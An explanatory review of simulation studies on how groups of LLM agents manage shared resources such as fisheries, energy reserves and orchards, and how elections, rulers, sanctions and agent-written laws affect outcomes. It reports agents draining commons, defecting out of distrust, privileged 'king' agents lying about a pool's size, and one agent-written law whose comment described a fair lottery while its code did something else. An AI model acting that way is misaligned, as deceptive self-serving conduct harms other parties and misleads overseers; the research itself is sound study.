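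Whether a mixed group of LLM agents keeps a shared resource alive can depend on how many of each model it contains. In a simulated fishery, groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini agents emptied the lake in the first month by taking 20 tons each. Curvo and colleagues placed different numbers of these agents with copies of DeepSeek-V3. One GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek agents overfished at first but cut back after the others proposed a limit of 10 tons, and the lake survived in every run. With two GPT-4o-minis, only one run in three lasted the year. With three or four, the fish were usually gone in the first month, before the agents could negotiate, because their first discussion comes after the first harvest.

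Even a majority of capable agents could not always keep the resource alive. Four copies of GPT-4-turbo, which did perfectly on their own, lasted less than four months on average when grouped with one GPT-4o-mini.

### An energy reserve without discussion

In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model acted as small electricity producers, each with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They could store power in their own batteries, give some to a shared reserve, cut their own use or draw from the reserve. The instructions told each agent to keep its own supply running and explained that heavy use of the reserve could leave less for everyone later. The agents could not negotiate or see one another's past choices, and they did not know how many rounds they would play.

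The reserve refills by r·S(1 − S/K) each round, where S is the energy stored, K is the capacity and r is the refill rate. It refills fastest when half full, by rK/4, and an empty reserve refills only if someone contributes. The four agents together needed 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) from it each round. The researchers changed only r, which set the fastest refill to 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round.

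The experiment consisted of 180 runs, ten for each of three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) in each of six conditions. All three models preserved the reserve when the refill could meet demand. At the lowest refill rate, 29 of 30 runs effectively emptied it within 24 rounds, typically between rounds 14 and 20. The agents then had to buy power from the grid, which they had been trying to avoid.

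The agents could have prevented this by using slightly less energy. Each agent used 10 kWh a night, and total demand exceeded the fastest refill by 1.83 kWh, or less than half a kWh per agent. Cutting use by about 5% would have roughly closed the gap.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated how agents that cared only about their own supply would behave if they planned ahead. With a discount factor of 0.95, which makes power ten rounds away worth about 60% as much as power now, these agents preserve the reserve. At 0.90, where it is worth about 35% as much, they drain it. The LLM groups depleted the reserve about as badly as self-interested planners with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92 would. This suggests that selfish instructions alone did not cause the depletion, since sufficiently patient selfish agents would have preserved the reserve. But the calculation considers only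 simple fixed strategies in an endless game, and poor planning, a misunderstanding of the refill rule or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

More reasoning helped only one of the three models. At the lowest refill rate, raising the reasoning effort cut Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46% to 10%. GPT's and Grok's shortfalls did not change significantly.

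### Frontier models in an orchard

The energy study leaves open whether stronger models would do better, because the three it tested are not the most capable ones. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in OpenSocialJax. In its harvest game, five agents share an orchard where apples come in up to five colours and three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules determine how many points each kind is worth and how fast it grows back. The agents cannot talk, but they can fire a beam that puts another agent out of action for 12 steps. Five copies of each model played three episodes together. Each episode has five trials of up to 400 steps with the same map and rules, and the agents carry notes from one trial to the next.

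The instructions explained that a patch eaten bare would produce nothing for the rest of the trial, but every team still emptied the orchard.

Claude Opus 5.5 kept the shared resource alive much longer than the other models and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6 Sol and between 8.3 and 9.3 for the rest. Its agents were better at waiting, both for apples to reach their most valuable stage and for patches to regrow. By the last trial they had discovered 76% of the hidden point values, slightly fewer than the 78% discovered by GPT-6 Sol's agents.

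The Claude agents' restraint did not last. After the first trial, one wrote, "Never take the last 3 of a patch." The orchard survived longest in the second trial. From the third trial on, almost all the agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile because others would strip the patches. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, advised itself to "eat the good ones before rivals do".

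This failure differs from the ones in 2024. The Claude agents understood how the orchard worked and at first acted on that understanding, but they stopped trusting the others to do the same. In social dilemma terms, they defected out of fear. Communication might have helped, but the experiment didn't test this because no team could talk. With only three episodes per model, small differences between the weaker teams mean little.

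Guo and colleagues then put Claude Opus 5.5 in a team with four other models. Its score in the orchard fell to their level, and the apples ran out as quickly as they did for the weaker models on their own. In the river-cleaning game, one Claude agent kept the river clean enough for apples to grow, but this greatly reduced its own score. One willing agent can sometimes provide a public good for everyone, but when it leaves apples on a tree, the others can take them.

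### Human players

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) compared people with GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest, the Melting Pot game on which the orchard is based. Groups of each kind played nine scenarios with communication and nine without. Every group also faced a computer-controlled player that harvested unsustainably and one to three shocks in which apples suddenly disappeared.

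People left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents did, both with and without communication. Both kinds of player ate at similar rates, so people may have preserved more by leaving the last apple on a tree. Communication made little difference to how much people left, but the GPT-4 groups left noticeably more when they could exchange messages. Even then, they did worse than people who could not communicate.

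The researchers then gave human groups a harder version, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, four times as many as before. About a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained at the end. They did not test GPT-4 on this version; its groups had emptied the original in under 250 steps.

The human advantage is clear only against GPT-4, an old model that played from text descriptions while the human players watched a screen and spoke aloud. GovSim, the energy study and OpenSocialJax had no human players, so we don't know how people would compare with Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol in the same game.

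### Groups of up to 256

All the groups so far had a handful of members. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoided running hundreds of models at once by having each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into code. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for strategies that served either the group or the individual user, and collected 512 of each kind from each model for each game.

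Their common-pool game resembles the lake, but players have only two choices. If everyone takes the smaller amount from a full stock, half remains and the stock recovers completely. If everyone takes twice as much, nothing is left. Players see only how many others took the smaller amount in the previous round. A game lasts 20 rounds, and the researchers measured the group's total earnings on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

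The experiment included 200 games for every mix of selfish and group-minded strategies (those meant to serve the group), in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. When all the strategies were group-minded, those written by Claude and GPT did well at every group size. Gemini's did well in groups of four, even with selfish strategies in the mix, but in groups of 64 its group-minded strategies reached only about 50%, a drop that a test with only a few agents would not have shown.

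Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of higher earners, running the simulation 100 times for each group size. By the end, the population was earning 91% of the possible range with groups of four, but 15% with groups of 64. The share of users choosing group-minded strategies was 56% with groups of four and 19% with groups of 64.

Chance helps cooperation in small groups. If half the population is group-minded, an average of one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of group-minded users. Those groups will earn a lot, and others will copy them. A random group of 64 will almost always be mixed, so its selfish users will have others to exploit.

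The results come from inexpensive models with low reasoning effort, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings. Willis and colleagues also gave the players no way to talk or identify who was taking too much, so a strategy could respond to overuse only by taking more itself, which also hurt the players who had held back.

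## Which rules and institutions help, and how does this connect to Cooperative AI?

When the agents in GovSim agreed on a catch limit, nothing stopped them from breaking it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested sanctions, elections, rulers and laws in groups of LLM agents. Groups with elected leaders made their resource last longer, but rulers with unlimited access usually emptied theirs. Being able to pass laws probably also made the resource last longer when there was plenty for everyone, but it did almost nothing when there was too little. These experiments address a question from the Cooperative AI research agenda.

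### The Cooperative AI agenda

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research that would help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. Much of the best-known work on game-playing AI, such as chess and Go programs, concerns games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe and colleagues believe such situations are fairly rare in the real world. They want more research on situations that mix common and conflicting interests, as commons dilemmas do, and they ask for progress on four capabilities:

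- *Understanding* means predicting what an action will do and what other agents want, believe and will do. Two players who want the same outcome can still miss it if one misjudges the other.
- *Communication* helps players coordinate. In Stag Hunt, a player who announces a plan to cooperate gives the other a reason to cooperate too. Talk works less well when a player can gain by lying.
- *Commitment* means making promises or threats that others can rely on. Talk alone can't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, but if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other does best by cooperating.
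- *Institutions* are the norms, rules and roles that shape how a group behaves. They can repeat a game, so that players have a future to protect, or attach rewards and penalties to it.

The agenda also explains why making each agent safe on its own is not enough. Suppose five companies fish one lake, and each runs an agent that does exactly what its company wants. The fish stock can still collapse because the companies' interests conflict. Dafoe and colleagues call coordination between a person and their agent a "vertical" problem, and coordination between several parties with interests of their own a "horizontal" one. They regard alignment research, which works mainly on the vertical problem, as complementary to Cooperative AI, which works mainly on the horizontal one.

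They also warn that cooperation can do harm. Group members may cooperate by excluding others, companies may collude on prices, and the ability to make credible promises is closely related to the ability to make credible threats.

The agenda shares several authors with the DeepMind work on learning agents. Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel co-wrote the paper on Gathering and Wolfpack, and Edward Hughes led the one on envy and guilt. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this field, helped pay for two later studies, one on elections and one on sanctions. Both teams included GovSim authors.

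### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adapted GovSim's lake for groups of eight agents and made fish growth unpredictable. Four agents were candidates, prompted to hold different values. *Altruistic* candidates put the group first even at their own expense, *prosocial* ones aimed to do well by the group, *individualistic* ones looked after themselves, and *competitive* ones tried to end up ahead of the others. In each of six cycles, the candidates wrote plans for managing the lake and the other four agents voted. The winning plan guided the group, but every agent still chose its own catch in private.

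Across three models, groups with elections caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders, and lasted 128.6% longer. The researchers also tested groups with one permanent leader. These are the results for GPT-4o when the prompts asked agents to be truthful:

| Leader | Total catch | Runs that lasted all six cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 0% |
| Elected | 179 | 63% |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 90% |
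| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 80% |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 40% |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 0% |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elections. But elections are useful when nobody knows in advance what a leader will be like, because voters can usually avoid a bad one. Competitive candidates often received no votes.

It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from voting. Half the agents in the groups with elections had assigned values, and some caught very little because their prompts told them to put the group first. The leaderless groups had no such agents. No comparison group had the same mix of agents but no election, so the unselfish candidates may have helped the lake simply by fishing less.

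Losing candidates also kept fishing. When the candidates leaned towards self-interest and the prompts allowed deception, only one GPT-4o group in ten lasted all six cycles. The competitive candidates in those groups caught an average of 24 tons per cycle, while an equal sustainable share of a full lake was about 6 tons. Voters could reject a competitive candidate's plan but could not limit that candidate's catch.

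### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent privileged access to the shared resource, whereas the elected leaders had no special claim on the fish. The simulation, SovSim, is modelled on a laboratory experiment that Ostrom and two colleagues ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the whole group leaves behind. The remainder then doubles, up to $120.

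In the basic version, all four agents choose at once and can take up to $30 each. A *boss* has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A *king* also chooses last and can take everything left. Averaged over eleven models, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, and 72.7% lower with a king. It was 87.3% lower when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

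Selfishness alone doesn't explain why the kings emptied the pool. If all four agents take $15 every round, the pool refills completely and each agent earns $20 a round, or $240 over the game. If the king takes the remaining $75 in the first round, it earns $25 and the game ends. A selfish king that planned ahead would therefore wait until the last round to empty the pool. The GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly this in the successful runs that Borah examined in detail, taking little at first and a large share at the end.

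GPT-4o-mini kings, by contrast, took nearly everything in the first round. Poor arithmetic had hurt many GovSim groups, but it doesn't explain this collapse, because the same model chose a sustainable amount every time when Borah tested that skill separately.

GPT-4o kings in SovSim kept the pool from collapsing in all five of their runs when they could not misreport its size, so a king does not always ruin a commons. As with the permanent leaders, the outcome depended largely on which agent held power. The other agents could not talk, punish the king or replace it, so the experiment does not show whether these abilities would have helped.

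### Rewards and punishments

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether LLM agents would pay to reward or punish one another. It uses a public goods game, so there is no resource to deplete. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. If all seven share one pot, a contributed token adds 1.6 tokens to the group's earnings but returns only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

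Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. Agents can't talk, and their labels change every round, so no agent can build a reputation.

Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment with a similar design. Agents run by o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4. The people punished more often than they rewarded. Every LLM did the reverse, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

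The sanctions may not have caused the cooperation, because the agents chose their own groups and cooperative models may prefer a group with sanctions. When o3-mini ran with medium reasoning effort, its agents chose the group with sanctions every time but contributed only 11 tokens. With high effort, in a single run, they earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so the loss must have come from punishments, which destroy four tokens each. Fines in the Harvest game wasted reward in a similar way.

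### Laws written as code

Researchers designed the institutions in the elections and SovSim experiments. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own. In this version of the lake, called GovSim-SelfGovern, each of five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if these don't cover the gap, it starves and leaves the game permanently.

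After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move fish between the agents' savings and a shared treasury, or remove members from the group. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the game and rejects any that breaks the basic rules, for example by creating fish out of nothing. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round.

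In three lakes, Rehm compared groups that could pass laws with groups that could only talk. Each percentage in the table covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models. A run counts as a success if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, even if the group has removed some of its members.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
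| Plenty | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough | falls from 50 to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little | falls from 50 to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

With plenty of fish, groups with laws succeeded in 30 of 40 runs, compared with 21 of 40 without them. This benefit is plausible but not established. The difference has a p-value of .035 on its own, but Rehm made six such comparisons, which raises the odds that at least one looks significant by luck. Correcting for this raises the p-value to .211. Four of the nine additional successes came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

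In the other two lakes, laws made almost no difference. When there is just enough, all five agents can survive only by saving fish early on. When there is too little, the lake alone can feed at most four in the long run. The agents often proposed removing members but rarely approved it. These figures cover 2,171 proposals from all three lakes:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
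|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Help for members in need | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victims named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, with nobody named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Rehm concludes that the voting, more than the drafting, stopped groups from saving themselves. But the drafting was often poor too. In the lake with too few fish for everyone, 91 of the 118 removal laws that named victims would have removed two or more members at once. Some of these laws may have gone further than necessary, since the lake could feed four members when healthy, though fewer once the group had overfished it.

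Only one of those 91 laws passed. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The remaining agent survived to the end, so the run counts as a success. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program ranked members by how long they had been in the game.

### The same removal, now or later

Some removal laws take effect only in a future emergency, such as when the fish stock falls below a certain level. If the emergency has not yet happened, the ballot shows nobody being removed. To test whether this affects the vote, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed the level at which it took effect. One version removed a member at once, and the ballot named that member. The other would remove a member only if the stock later fell to 10 tons. Across nearly 2,400 ballots, including control versions, voters approved the immediate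 removal 8% of the time and the deferred one 55% of the time.

The two versions differ in both timing and naming, so a follow-up experiment varied them separately:

| Approval | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had a larger effect than naming the victim, which mattered mostly when the victim was the voter. Approval of a deferred removal fell from 54% to 15% when the ballot named the voter, but only from 56% to 51% when it named someone else.

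About two-thirds of the voters who saw the deferred version mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, so most had not overlooked it. Showing voters the full code instead of the summary lowered approval of both versions but left a large gap, 4% against 35%.

Rehm takes these results as evidence that the form of a choice matters more than the agents' ethical beliefs. The effect of timing doesn't justify this conclusion, because a law that removes somebody today is a different policy from one that may never remove anybody, and a voter could reasonably prefer the second. The effect of naming is better evidence, because adding the name changed what voters knew without changing the law.

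### A shared treasury

In the lake with too little, Rehm also started the group with 100 tons in the shared treasury, which the agents could use only by passing a law to distribute it. Success rose from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40 runs), and all five agents survived in ten of those 11. Proposals to remove members fell from 147 to 49.

The treasury made it possible for everyone to survive by adding food. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents need 7 tons a round more than it can sustainably provide, and the treasury's 100 tons cover that gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. Even so, 29 of the 40 groups failed because they didn't share out the reserve in time or control their fishing. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 succeeded in three each, and the other five models never succeeded.

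Giving agents more time to reason, without a treasury, also raised success to 27.5%, but all eleven successful groups had removed members. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised success to only 15%, an increase that could be due to chance.

### Do the results apply to deployed agents?

Companies already let AI agents act on their behalf, and several agents may share a budget, a computer network or a supply of API credits, which pay for calls to a model or other online service. Each extra call can help one agent's task but leave less for the others. Faulkner and colleagues mention computing networks, self-driving vehicles and factory robots as possible uses for self-governing groups, and urge extreme caution. Borah argues that developers should test how agents behave under unequal power before relying on them. None of these studies observed deployed agents using up a shared resource,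 so the evidence for concern comes from simulations.

The best evidence for that concern is how widely the failures occur. Of the eleven models in SovSim, only GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool from collapsing in every run where the king could not misreport the pool's size. Models from several companies failed, including some that could do the necessary arithmetic, and the orchard experiments of October 2026 found similar problems in stronger models. Unequal access is also common in real organisations.

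One reason for scepticism is that prompts easily change the results. In another of Rehm's experiments, agents in a lake with scarce resources voted on a law for their own removal. They approved it 34% of the time with no added instructions, 91% after a note about duty to the community, and 2.5% after a note telling them to put their own survival first. The duty note also included praise for hard choices and the promise of a reward, so duty alone may not explain the increase. Similarly, the competitive leaders in the election study overfished partly because their prompts made them competitive. In GovSim, some models that emptied the lake did well when the same problem involved household rubbish.

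Some findings are more robust. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the settings of their game and retold it as a story, Llama-3.3-70B still tended to cooperate and o1-mini still tended to defect. Sensitivity to wording is also not very reassuring, because a company may well prompt its agent to put the company's interests first.

A better reason for doubt is that many shared digital resources don't behave like a lake. A monthly allowance of API credits refills in full however much the agents used, like the apples in Gathering. The account owner can also set a firm limit for each agent, which nobody in GovSim could do. The comparison fits better where no single owner controls access and overuse does lasting damage, for example if agents from many companies overload a free public service until its operator shuts it down.
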